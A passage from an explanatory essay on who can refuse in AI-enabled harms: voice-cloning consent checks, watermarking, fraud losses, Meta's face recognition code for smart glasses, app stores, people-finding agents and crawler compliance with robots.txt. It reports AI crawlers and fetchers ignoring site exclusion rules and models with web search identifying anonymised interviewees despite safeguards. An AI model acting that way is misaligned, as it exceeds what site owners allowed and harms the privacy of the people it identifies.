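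In one common design, a program called an encoder turns the clip into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice, much as face search software makes a faceprint. A second program uses the list to turn typed text into speech in that voice. Other models treat the clip as the beginning of a recording and continue it with new words. Resemble AI's *Our Commitment to Consent* (2024) says that making a synthetic voice once took hours in a studio. Some systems now need only a single sentence, according to *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) from Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Most voicemail greetings would therefore give these systems enough audio to copy a voice.

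### Six services and one employee's voice

For the March 2025 study, researchers took existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee and tried to clone the voice with each service, according to IT Brew (2025). NBC Miami lists what the services required and what they charged:

| Service | Evidence of consent | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box | Free |
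| PlayHT | A ticked box | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box | Free |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | $1 |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent | Free |

The researchers easily got past Resemble's requirement. Descript's was harder to get past, although they noted a weakness in it too. This explains why NBC counts five services with poor safeguards and Consumer Reports counts four that took no basic steps.

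The study used one voice and a handful of products, so it can't show how often customers misuse them. But a small sample is enough to show how much protection a ticked consent box gives, because a service that accepts one customer's word without checking will presumably accept the next customer's too.

The services also knew little about their customers. Claburn, a reporter for The Register, notes that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account. If the police had asked one of them who made a particular clone, the most useful information it could provide might have been a free email address.

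Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out in a petition that no US federal law specifically prohibited faking a person's voice without consent. A rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, prohibited impersonating governments and businesses but not individuals. Grace Gedye, who wrote the study, argued that some of the products might still violate general consumer protection law.

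### What the companies have changed

Speechify appears to have changed the least. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, alleges that the company still relied on a ticked box in July 2026. Speechify also shows the customer a script to read aloud, but the complaint alleges that this step does nothing to establish consent.

If the allegation is right, the script may be worse than no safeguard, because it takes up honest customers' time and gives everyone else the impression that Speechify checks. The testers say they cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and that the service read out known scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. The only new obstacle is the price. Cloning now comes with a plan that costs $19 a month, and Speechify charges for a full year at once, according to the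 complaint. The federation has asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate.

ElevenLabs now describes much stronger measures in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). The company says its Voice CAPTCHA compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the customer reading a newly generated script. The company also blocks some famous voices and scans text for signs of fraud.

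A company may apply a good check to only some of its products, so that list doesn't prove that every product is protected. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs named Voice CAPTCHA and its blocked list in its reply to the Consumer Reports study, but the researchers had only needed to tick a box to clone their colleague's voice. An outside test of every way to make a clone would show whether ticking a box is still enough.

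Descript still requires a recorded statement. Its current rules forbid cloning a voice from artificial audio and let customers upload a statement on behalf of someone else, such as a narrator who works elsewhere. Some of the voices it offers run on ElevenLabs models, so the public can use one company's model under another company's consent rules.

Resemble called permission "non-negotiable" in its 2024 statement on consent, and its hosted service requires it. But in May 2025, two months after the study, the company released Chatterbox, an open-weight voice cloning model that anyone can run without Resemble's consent check.

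### What a consent recording can establish

Checking consent well is easier for voices than for most other things an AI service might check. The evidence of consent is itself a sample of the voice, so the service can compare it with the recordings submitted for cloning. An encoder turns both into lists of numbers, which the service compares much as a face search engine compares faceprints. The service accepts the recordings if the lists are similar enough.

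Ahmed (2024), Resemble's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in April 2024 that the company blocked any customer whose consent clip did not match the other clips. Microsoft uses a recorded statement in the same way. But a match shows only that two recordings have the same speaker, not that the speaker was there and agreed. This is why the study could find fault with Resemble even though it had a matching system.

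Companies have tried several ways to close that gap. OpenAI requires the speaker to read a set sentence, which it provides in 16 languages, and rejects any recording that departs from the wording. ElevenLabs generates a new script each time, which makes an old recording less useful. Hugging Face recommends a new sentence that names the particular model, spoken directly into a microphone.

Hugging Face's demonstration then makes the clone from the consent recording itself. Descript does much the same, and tells customers that how they read the statement will affect how the clone sounds. This leaves no separate sample that could belong to someone else. Hugging Face admits that its method isn't foolproof, and any such check is weaker while other speech software is freely available.

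A false alarm does little harm here. Suppose a service wrongly rejects 2% of a million honest customers because they have a cold or a bad microphone. If each of those 20,000 spends a minute recording the sentence again, they lose about 333 hours in total. A film company can ask an actor it has hired to record the sentence, but a PimEyes customer who is investigating someone can't ask that person for a selfie, so a selfie check there would block far more honest uses.

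Requiring a recorded consent statement most disadvantages people who can no longer speak, a group Hugging Face gives as a leading example of who benefits from voice cloning. Descript won't clone the voice of anyone who can't record the statement. Someone with a progressive disease can record it in advance, but someone who has lost their speech to a stroke can't. A reasonable exception would let the service use old recordings if a hospital or speech therapist confirms the person's wishes.

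### Famous voices, real names and watermarks

ElevenLabs checks uploads against a list of politicians, celebrities and other people whom fraudsters are likely to imitate. The list had hundreds of names in March 2025. The company can refuse uploads that match the list without knowing the customer's purpose, because hardly anyone other than the president has a good reason to clone the president's voice, and satirists can hire an impressionist instead.

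Deciding whose voices to block is difficult. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) describes a test of six cloning tools by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, before that year's elections. The tools produced convincing fakes in about 80% of attempts. ElevenLabs did best because it blocked the American and British politicians, but it cloned the European ones. A list of politicians would not have included Del Mastro's daughter.

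An identity check protects private people as much as famous ones, but, as with face search, it only records who the customer was. A fraudster who would lie about consent may not do so under their real name. For most customers, a consent recording would do more good than an identity check and require less personal information.

Watermarks also work after the voice has been copied. The service changes the sound in ways that people can't hear but detection software can recognise. ElevenLabs has recently begun to add SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, and says it can trace recordings to the account that made them. It has also worked on attaching signed labels to its audio files, but those labels don't help in a phone call, which transmits the sound and not the file.

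A watermark has to survive the distortions that ordinary equipment adds to a recording. In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer and colleagues (2025) tested four methods against compression, background noise and echo. Training a method on such distortions usually made its watermark more robust, but not always enough to survive them. In *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods and found none that survived every distortion they tried.

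A watermark is hard to preserve over a phone call because the network discards part of the sound and compresses the rest. ElevenLabs has not said how often its new watermark survives a call. Even a perfect watermark would not have helped Del Mastro during the call, because her phone wasn't running a detector. A phone company could run one, but it would have to analyse its customers' conversations, and some calls with a synthetic voice come from people who can't speak without one.

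### OpenAI's decision to hold back

In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, and gave it to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it was being cautious because of the potential for misuse. A year later, Biometric Update reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were still withholding their voice cloning tools from wider release.

OpenAI has since partly loosened this policy. Customers must apply to its sales team before they can make a voice from a recording, and each organisation can make at most 20. OpenAI also still requires the consent recording. By contrast, any API customer can have OpenAI's software invent a voice from a description, such as "warm" or "mid-range", though OpenAI forbids customers to ask for a named person's voice.

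Separating the two products is sensible because a company can get a pleasant voice for its helpline without using anyone's recording, and a description of pitch is not enough for a fraudster to imitate a particular person's daughter.

It is harder to say how much fraud the restriction prevents. While OpenAI held Voice Engine back, four other services offered custom voice clones for free, and a refusal prevents fraud only to the extent that using another supplier is more trouble. OpenAI's restraint kept its own product out of scams and perhaps kept a better clone off the market for a while, but it did little to limit access to voice cloning.

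### What a downloaded model changes

The open-weight models go further than a careless service, because they remove the supplier from the transaction.

| Safeguard | When the customer uses a hosted service | When someone runs a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Consent check | Strong, if the speaker has to be present | Absent, unless the new owner adds one |
| Blocked list | Protects the people on it | Absent, unless the new owner adds one |
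| Identity check | Leaves a record of who made the clone | There is no account to check |
| Watermark | Helps investigators trace a recording | Works only if the new owner keeps it |
| Withholding the model | Removes one supplier | Comes too late once copies are in circulation |

Chatterbox adds a watermark by default. This may help with people who never think about the watermark, but they are probably not the people who intend to commit fraud.

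An open model is hard to withdraw after it is published. In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, an open model for generating long conversations in realistic voices. Within weeks it removed the speech generation code, saying that people had used it in ways the company had not intended, but others had already made copies. If the misuse had happened on its hosted service, Microsoft could have closed those people's accounts.

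Gedye acknowledged that open-source cloning software complicates the case for stricter services, but thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better. This is right for casual misuse, because running a model at home takes some skill and a suitable computer, while using a website takes only an email address and a few minutes. The argument is less convincing for organised fraud, because a gang that makes hundreds of calls a day can set up a downloaded model once and use it for all of them.

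### One fake call, several layers

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The magician said it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

| Who | What they did | Penalty |
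|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice | Suspended the account within a week of the calls | None |
| Lingo Telecom, the phone carrier | Sent out the calls with the highest level of caller verification | $1 million, in an August 2024 settlement |
| Federal Communications Commission, the regulator | Ruled on February 8 that the existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI voices | Not applicable |
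| Steve Kramer | Organised the calls | $6 million fine, made final in September 2024 |

A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025, so the fine was the main penalty.

ElevenLabs was in the best position to prevent the call. It had the president's voice and the text of the message before anyone dialled, and a sitting president is an obvious name to put on a blocked list. Lingo knew nothing about the voice, but it vouched for its customer's right to use the number shown on voters' screens without checking properly. That number belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

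The regulator fined Lingo because carriers already had a legal duty to verify callers. Cloning services had no comparable duty. The settlement required Lingo to check its customers more carefully, which should help against other fake calls, including those from human impersonators. But it gave cloning companies no direct reason to change. More than two years later, the Consumer Federation of America's testers used Speechify to clone Biden's voice from a speech and repeat the New Hampshire message word for word.

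Under the regulator's February ruling, callers who use AI voices in robocalls generally need the recipient's consent, as they did for older recorded and artificial voices. The ruling did not ban AI voices from phone calls, and it is narrower than some reports suggest. It gives the authorities a clearer case against someone like Kramer, whom they could identify, but is much less of a threat to a caller in another country.

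### How much of the money involves a cloned voice

The best available figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Total losses for 2025 were $20.877 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI account for $893 million of that, or 4.3%, which is less than the publicity would suggest.

Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment fraud. Some of those schemes used fake voices of celebrities and chief executives, so a list of blocked voices might do more good than you would expect from so few names. Others used AI to write messages. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the AI-related losses and 0.02% of all losses.

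Somewhere between 0.02% and 4.3% of reported losses can therefore be tied to cloned voices, and the FBI's categories don't allow a more precise estimate. For example, businesses lost another $30 million to email fraud involving AI, and an unknown fraction of that fraud used cloned voices.

Both ends of the range could be wrong. The FBI's label depends on what victims report, and a victim who never suspected a clone would not mention one. Another victim might blame AI when the caller was a human actor sobbing on a bad line, a method that worked before cloning existed. In a Gallup survey that Arshad cites, 12% of the scams people reported involved AI or a deepfake, but this figure also depends on what victims noticed, and it covers much more than voices.

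The FTC reports that people lost about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, including $3.5 billion to imposter scams. According to Axios, it has no separate figure for voice cloning. If cloned voices account for even a few percent of the imposter losses, they do serious harm, but a safeguard that works against every kind of imposter scam could prevent far more losses.

### Phones, banks and a second call

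Caller authentication is one safeguard of that kind. When a call begins, the first carrier attaches a digital signature that shows how much it has verified about the caller. At the highest level, the carrier knows the customer and confirms their right to use the number. At lower levels, it knows only who the customer is, or only where the call entered its network. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can warn the person answering or block the call.

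This helps when a fraudster pretends to call from a bank's number, provided the first carrier is honest and careful. Lingo's signature on the Biden calls was worthless because Lingo had not been careful. Authentication also covers only the number. The call Del Mastro received came from a number she didn't recognise, and even a valid signature would have shown only that the caller was entitled to use it.

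A bank knows less about the lie but has more time to stop the fraud. The man on the phone had to keep Del Mastro frightened for five hours. If the transfer company had held each payment until the next day, she would have gone to the grocery store, found that her daughter wasn't there, and been able to cancel the payments.

Fraud is rare, so most of the payments a bank delayed would probably be legitimate. But a delay is much milder than a refusal because legitimate payments still arrive. The bank can also limit delays to unusual cases, such as a customer's first large transfer abroad.

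Britain has given its banks both the power and a reason to do this. Since October 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer. New rules that month also required them to reimburse most victims tricked into sending domestic payments, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks normally splitting the cost equally. The reimbursement rules don't cover transfers abroad, so a British victim in Del Mastro's position would probably not have got the money back.

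The most complete and cheapest check is to call the relative on a number the family already uses. It works whether the voice came from ElevenLabs, a downloaded model or a good actor. Del Mastro learned the truth within moments of calling her daughter. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, was about to send money to someone posing as his son's attorney when his real son called. Checking this way fits the end-to-end argument well, because the family can confirm who is speaking, which the network between them can't do.

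The same precaution suits companies. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with fake colleagues. That is roughly five times what American victims reported losing to distress scams in all of 2025. The worker was suspicious at first, but the familiar faces and voices were reassuring. A company can require a second call for every large payment, so that employees don't have to decide under pressure whether a request from their boss is real.

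Families have no such procedure, and fraudsters work hard to keep them from stopping to think. The man who called Del Mastro ordered her not to speak and sent her from place to place. Grobman and Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices, both recommend agreeing on a code word. That can work without a second phone, but only if a terrified parent remembers to ask for it. A bank clerk is calmer and can ask the customer to phone the relative before sending the money.

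## Can the application that joins the parts refuse?

The developer who joins a pipeline's parts into an application knows what the pipeline is for, but the suppliers of those parts usually don't. However, the developer may also be the person who intends the harm, and then has no reason to make the application refuse.

How likely the application is to refuse depends on who builds it. A large company has to worry about regulators and its reputation. A small developer usually needs an app store to reach customers, so the store can refuse even if the developer won't. People who write a program for their own use, as I-XRAY's builders did, don't need anyone's permission.

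### Meta's NameTag

In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta was working on face recognition for its smart glasses, internally called NameTag. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had reportedly considered one version that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and another that could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram.

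The second version would have had much of I-XRAY's functionality in a single product. Meta would not have needed PimEyes, because it already has the photos and the matching names.

According to a Meta document quoted by Biometric Update, the company planned to launch "during a dynamic political environment", when it expected the groups most likely to attack it to be busy with other concerns.

EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate on the day the story broke. On March 31, EPIC and 63 other organisations wrote to Meta, its eyewear partner and several government departments. Two weeks later, a coalition of more than 70 groups led by the American Civil Liberties Union urged Meta to halt its plans and publicly disavow them. In May, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into the glasses, including the collection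 of facial geometry, according to National Law Review's *Texas AG Opens Investigation Into Meta Glasses* (2026).

Meanwhile, much of the software was already on people's phones. On June 4, WIRED reported that it had found dormant face recognition code in Meta AI, the app that connects the glasses to a phone. Digital Trends reports that Meta had begun adding the code in January and that people had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Fewer people could have used the feature, since Meta has sold far fewer than 50 million pairs of glasses and the app also works as an ordinary chatbot.

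The code included three AI models. One found a face in a picture, another cropped it, and a third turned it into a faceprint that the app could compare with others stored on the phone. If the app found a match, it would alert the wearer. This system was in the phone app, where Meta could add or remove it with a routine update. PhoneArena's *Why you should be worried about Meta’s hidden feature* incorrectly places it on the glasses.

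Meta released an update without the code on June 5. Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman who had answered the I-XRAY students, said the feature was only a pilot and that Meta had made no "final decision on what to do here, if anything", according to Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Meta had also said that the feature did not exist, which was true only in the sense that customers couldn't use it.

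### What made Meta stop

Publicity seems to have led Meta to remove the facial recognition code after months of letters had failed to. The code stayed in the app through the campaign and the start of the Texas investigation, and was gone a day after WIRED described it. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta denied the timing was related. The denial is hard to believe, though Meta could have scheduled the update before the WIRED article appeared. The campaign may still be why Meta hadn't switched the feature on by June.

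Outsiders could find the code because it ran on customers' phones. The Threat Lab at the EFF, an American digital rights group, confirmed WIRED's findings through static analysis (examining a program without running it). If Meta had compared the faces on its own servers, researchers would probably have seen only an app that uploaded pictures, as it already does when someone asks the AI assistant about them. So keeping faceprints on the phone is better for privacy partly because it lets other people check what the company has built.

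The threat of lawsuits is another possible reason for restraint. In 2019, as part of a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Meta agreed to obtain "affirmative express consent" from users before scanning their faces, according to Gizmodo (2026). That promise is hard to apply to glasses, because the person in front of the camera may have no account with Meta and no chance to consent.

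Illinois law is a more direct threat. It lets people sue a company for taking their faceprints without written consent. They can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. If Meta's glasses unlawfully scanned 100,000 people in Illinois (an invented figure), the company could owe them at least $100 million. Facebook had already paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case about photo tagging, and Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 in a similar dispute.

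NameTag's design might have weakened this threat, however, because Meta could argue that it never possessed faceprints that stayed on the wearer's phone. An Illinois appeals court accepted a similar argument from Apple in 2022 about the face and fingerprint data that unlock its devices. But Apple's customers had chosen to store their own data, and passers-by whose faces the glasses capture have not made that choice.

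### The retreat of 2021

Meta had given up face recognition once before, in November 2021. PBS's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021) reported that the company would shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photos and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. Meta's *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021) cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators.

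Meta said it would limit face recognition to a narrow set of uses, such as unlocking a device or regaining access to a locked account. Those uses verify identity by comparing someone's face with a stored picture of the same person, who is present and usually wants the comparison to succeed. NameTag would have compared a face with those of many people to find out whose it was, which is the kind of recognition Meta had just abandoned on Facebook.

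Deleting a billion faceprints was a more serious step than removing some code, but Meta could have reversed it. The company kept DeepFace, the software that made the faceprints, according to ID Tech Wire, and people's photos remained on Facebook. Suppose Meta wanted to process ten photos of each of a billion people, and each photo took a hundredth of a second. One computer would need about three years, but a thousand computers would finish in 28 hours. (The ten photos and the hundredth of a second are invented.)

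By 2026 Meta could also use another company's software. WIRED found evidence in the app that Meta had licensed face recognition from Rank One, an American firm now called ROC. The licence also covered liveness detection, which checks whether a camera is viewing a real person or a picture of one. Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project* notes that ROC earns about 80% of its revenue from government customers, including the US Marshals Service and the military. Neither company has commented on their relationship.

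Rank One could have refused to sell, but many other companies sell software that compares faces. The scarce component was Meta's collection of names and photos, which only Meta could withhold.

The 2021 restraint lasted a little over four years, and the second one looks weaker. According to the EFF, Meta would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring NameTag back. About five weeks after Meta removed the code, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said in an interview that the company was exploring face identification for the glasses, according to Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026). Bosworth was describing much the same idea as WIRED's reporting, which Stone had called "shoddy".

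The EFF concludes that people can't rely on the goodwill of large technology companies and need privacy laws that let them sue. Meta's history supports this conclusion. It stopped practices when they became embarrassing or expensive, and both times it kept the means to resume them.

### A version that would not have named Hoda

Bosworth made a reasonable case for the feature. He said that blind users most often asked to know who was in the room with them, and that some veterans with brain injuries wanted help remembering whom they were talking to. In the version he described, the glasses would recognise only people the wearer had met while wearing them. The faceprints would stay encrypted on the wearer's device, and Meta would not build a central database.

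An application that requires a meeting before it stores a face is much better than I-XRAY. Nguyen could not have used it to learn the name of a stranger on a train platform. Only an application can make this kind of refusal, because PimEyes can't tell whether its customer knows the person in a photo.

A small list of faces also makes the results more reliable. Suppose the software confuses two different people once in every million comparisons, and the wearer passes 1,000 people a day and has stored 200 acquaintances. The glasses make 200,000 comparisons a day and give a false alert about once every five days. If they compared each face with a billion public accounts instead, every passer-by would produce about 1,000 false matches.

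The weakness is that the person being remembered doesn't have to agree. In one of Bosworth's examples, a wearer tells the glasses, "okay, this is David, remember this person." A man could store his former partner's face the same way, and the glasses would pick her out of a crowd for him. He already knows her name, so a rule against identifying strangers wouldn't protect her. Meta could require the person to confirm on their own phone, which would be a small burden at a party but a larger one for a wearer whose memory is failing.

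The dormant code also appears to have done more than Bosworth described. Constantin reports that it stored faces it did not recognise. The reason could be innocent, such as letting the wearer add a name later. But the wearer would still be carrying a collection of strangers' faces, which a later update could compare with a larger database.

### App stores and small developers

A small developer has less to lose than Meta, and journalists are less likely to examine its code. But most people get their phone apps from Apple's or Google's app stores, which review apps before offering them. The stores are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense because they can refuse to distribute an app.

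An app store can also tell fairly well what an app is for. An app that identifies strangers has to advertise this to attract customers, and a reviewer can try it out. The reviewer doesn't know what each customer will do with the app, but may not need to if the app has few legitimate uses.

Apple's rules forbid apps that compile personal information from sources other than the user, or without the user's explicit consent, even if the information comes from public databases. This seems to cover I-XRAY and people-search sites, although some people-search companies have offered iPhone apps anyway.

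The best-known early refusal was Google's ban on face recognition apps for its Glass headset. In early 2014 a small company, FacialNetwork, was testing a Glass app, also called NameTag, that matched strangers' faces with online profiles. Google's ban kept the app out of the headset's official marketplace, and it never reached a large audience. But there was little time to see whether the ban worked, because Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015.

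Clearview was harder to stop. It distributed its iPhone app through an Apple programme that lets companies share internal software without the App Store's normal review. Apple disabled Clearview's developer account in February 2020 for breaking the programme's rules. Apple's refusal stopped the iPhone app from working, but it didn't affect Clearview's index, which police customers could still search through a website.

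Tea is a harder case because many of its users had good reasons to use it. Women used the app to post photos of men they were dating and ask whether anyone had had bad experiences with them. It also offered reverse image search and background checks. The app presumably helped some women avoid dangerous men, but it also let strangers see photos of some men and unproven accusations against them.

Apple removed Tea and a rival app for men in October 2025. It said that both had failed to meet its moderation and privacy requirements, and that it had received complaints that minors' personal information was being posted. Tea had topped Apple's download chart that July, so many people had already installed it by the time Apple removed it. Both apps remained on Google's store.

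A safeguard in an application can also harm its users. Tea had asked women to prove who they were with a selfie or an identity document, and in July 2025 a security breach exposed about 13,000 of those pictures.

An app store is therefore useful mainly against products that need a large audience. It can keep an easy stalking app away from millions of casual users, who are the most likely to give up. Dormant code is harder for it to catch, since a reviewer who tried Meta's app in the spring would have seen nothing unusual. It has no influence over websites or programs installed on someone's own laptop.

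### When the builder is the only user

When a private individual builds the application, no one else can refuse to join the parts. The suppliers can still refuse their steps, but the only other safeguards are the law and the people in charge of the place where someone uses the tool. In 2026, several governments began to consider restricting smart glasses or what people do with them. Kimery (2026) reports in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* that regulators were moving from warnings to restrictions by October.

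As of the summer, no country had banned smart glasses outright, though a few had outlawed them in certain settings (TechRadar, *Could Meta Ray-Bans be banned in Europe?*). The G7 data protection authorities (2026) give exam rooms and courtrooms as examples of places that restrict the glasses under their own rules.

Australia decided against an import ban when it proposed changes to its privacy law at the start of September. The changes would let people ask platforms to erase their personal data. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) objected that this leaves the work to individuals, and that the attorney-general had left any bans to local councils and businesses, which would have to pay to monitor them.

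Brisbane's council has begun to ban filming people without their consent at public pools. Swimmers can still bring the glasses in, according to Virtual Reality News. OECD's *Norway Plans Stricter Regulation of AI-Enabled Smart Glasses to Protect Privacy* (2026) reports that Norway's government is considering a ban on face recognition in public spaces, which would address the problem of I-XRAY more directly.

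| Measure | What it restricts | Would it have covered the search for Hoda? |
|---|---|---|
| Exam room and courtroom rules | Wearing the glasses inside | No, he was on a train platform |
| Brisbane's pool rule | Filming people without consent | No, unless it also applied to stations |
| Australia's proposed right of erasure | Keeping personal data after a request to delete it | Only if he had already asked the right companies |
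| Norway's possible ban | Face recognition in public spaces | Probably, depending on the wording |

A rule about wearing the glasses is easiest to enforce where someone already checks people at the door. If 200 students arrive for an exam and half wear glasses, an invigilator who needs 15 seconds to inspect each pair will take 25 minutes. That is tolerable a few times a year, but a busy station would need hundreds of inspectors. The checks are also getting harder because, as the G7 authorities point out, manufacturers now try to make the glasses look ordinary.

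Banning the device also does little to prevent identification. A builder who can't wear the glasses can use a phone, while a blind visitor may lose a useful aid. Norway's approach avoids both problems because it would apply to the act of recognising someone with any camera. But it would be very hard to enforce against someone acting alone, since neither Hoda nor a police officer on the platform could have known that Hoda's face was going to a search engine.

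Regulators can also ask the manufacturer for help. MLex's *Australia online-safety regulator calls for smart-glasses safeguards* (2026) reports that the regulator warned on August 31 that glasses combined with face recognition and generative AI could enable stalking. The regulator has also called for the automatic blurring of faces, which would stop a pipeline like I-XRAY from using the glasses' camera.

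Few people would want glasses that blurred their own children, though. To blur only strangers, the glasses would have to recognise the wearer's family and friends, so this safeguard would need a feature much like NameTag.

### When an agent does the joining

I-XRAY's builders spent four days writing the program that connected its parts. With an agent, a user could upload a photo and ask in one sentence for the person's name and address. The agent would then connect the parts itself, choosing the searches, reading the pages and looking in the directory.

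This gives the model much of the information it lacked in I-XRAY, where it had to judge a few web pages in isolation. It now has the original request, the photo and the result of each search, and it can stop at any point. It still can't determine the user's motive, because someone trying to return a lost wallet might make the same request as a stalker.

OpenAI's exception for private information that the user supplies doesn't cover an agent that looks up a home address itself. In 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. It recognised then that a report combining scattered facts about a person can help someone who wants to harm that person, even if each fact is harmless on its own.

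An agent can also give a partial answer, which a face search engine usually can't. Suppose a woman suspects that a man on a dating site is using someone else's photo. PimEyes would return links that identify whoever is in the picture. An agent could read the pages and tell her only that the photo appears elsewhere under a different name. That gives her most of what she needs without identifying the man in the photo.

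Suppose 2% of such requests come from people who intend harm, and each does $1,000 of damage if given a full answer, an average of $20 per request. A full answer is worth $30 to an honest user, and a partial one is worth $25. Refusing everyone loses 98% of $30, or $29.40 per request, which is more than the harm it prevents. Giving everyone the partial answer loses 98% of $5, or $4.90. The partial answer is the better policy as long as it doesn't help misusers much and at least a quarter of them don't find the name some other way.

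A hosted agent also has the means to refuse, since its provider can review an account's history and close the account. The work of joining the parts moves from a private laptop to the computers of a large company, which has some of the same reasons for restraint as Meta. But the agent makes misuse easier, because a stalker no longer needs to know how to program.

In research published in 2026, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tested widely available models with web search on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The models linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, which in some cases was enough to identify the person. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, but the research shows more about how well agents identify people than about how often they refuse. The sample is small, and scientists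 who discuss their published work are unusually easy to find. However, these scientists had reason to think they were anonymous, unlike the Hacker News users in the study by Lermen and colleagues.

Lermen and colleagues also ran tests without an agent in charge, in which they fixed the sequence of steps and used language models within it to match accounts belonging to the same person. In the best result, this method found 68% of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches it reported were correct. The best older method found almost none at the same accuracy.

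Their agent did about as well on Hacker News, although the tasks were different enough that the comparison is rough. The comparison suggests that someone could still get similar results from a program that joins the steps, even if every hosted agent refused to help. An AI coding assistant can now write much of such a program, and it may have no more information about the program's purpose than I-XRAY's language model had about Hoda.

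## Can the sources of the data refuse?

A program that someone writes at home still needs web pages to read and a directory to search. I-XRAY got photos and names from ordinary websites and home addresses from a people-search site.

Website operators can turn a crawler away, but they rarely know what its owner will do with the copied data. The operators of a people-search site, however, know that visitors are trying to find someone, and they could refuse by leaving that person out of the results.

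### How a website turns crawlers away

The oldest safeguard is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The rules can apply to one named crawler or to all crawlers. Nothing enforces the file, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to comply.

A login wall shows pages only to people with accounts. The site can then count the pages each account opens, close accounts that open too many, and hold their owners to the terms of service. But the wall keeps out casual readers and search engines, so a newspaper or a small business can't easily use one.

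A rate limit caps the number of pages one visitor can open in a given time. At 300 pages an hour, one visitor would need about 380 years to copy a billion pages. Large scrapers get around this by dividing the work among many connections. Like PimEyes's daily limits, a rate limit also does little against someone with a single target.

Some sites leave the blocking to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for about a fifth of all websites and can stop a crawler before it reaches them. Cloudflare can also notice a crawler that behaves oddly across thousands of sites, which no single site could do. In July 2025 it began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. If these measures fail, a site can sue, but by then the scraper usually has the pages.

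Many site owners haven't asked crawlers to stay away. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a report by Zyte, which sells scraping tools, found that 12.7% of leading websites named AI crawlers in robots.txt and another 27.2% disallowed all bots. About a quarter had no robots.txt file.

### How often crawlers ignore the request

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared how bots responded to increasingly strict rules. The mildest was a request to slow down, and the strictest was a request to fetch nothing. Under the strictest rule, a compliant bot opens only robots.txt, so the study measured the share of each bot's requests that went to that file. A bot that read the file 10 times and opened 40 other pages would score 0.2.

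Bots were less likely to comply with the stricter rules. This is unsurprising, since obeying a rule to slow down only delays a crawler's owner a little, while obeying a rule to stay out means going without the data. Robots.txt is therefore weakest when a site's owner most wants to refuse. Behaviour varied widely between bots, and Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI made notable efforts to have their crawlers comply.

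Compliance with robots.txt appears to have worsened since then. TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to websites, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% earlier. Digiday reported that the figure was 30% by the fourth quarter and that ChatGPT was the worst offender.

Part of the rise may come from websites disallowing more pages. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt and opens pages at random. If sites disallow 10% of pages, 10% of its requests break the rules. If they later disallow 30%, 30% of its requests break the rules, although the bot's behavior hasn't changed.

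Two other problems distort the figures. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research in which some of the apparent disobedience came from spoofing, where one operator's bot uses the name of another's. Spoofing makes well-known companies look worse than they are. The count may also miss bots that give no name, which would make the total too low. A company that builds a face index against websites' wishes has good reason not to name its bot.

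The rules also work poorly for lookups like I-XRAY's. AI companies distinguish crawlers, which copy pages in bulk, from fetchers, which open a page because a user has just asked about it. OpenAI and Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, have both taken the position that robots.txt need not apply to a user's own request. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) covers fetchers in the first half of 2026. A program that reads a few pages about one man is a fetcher, so it can work even if every crawler obeys the rules.

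### What blocking achieves

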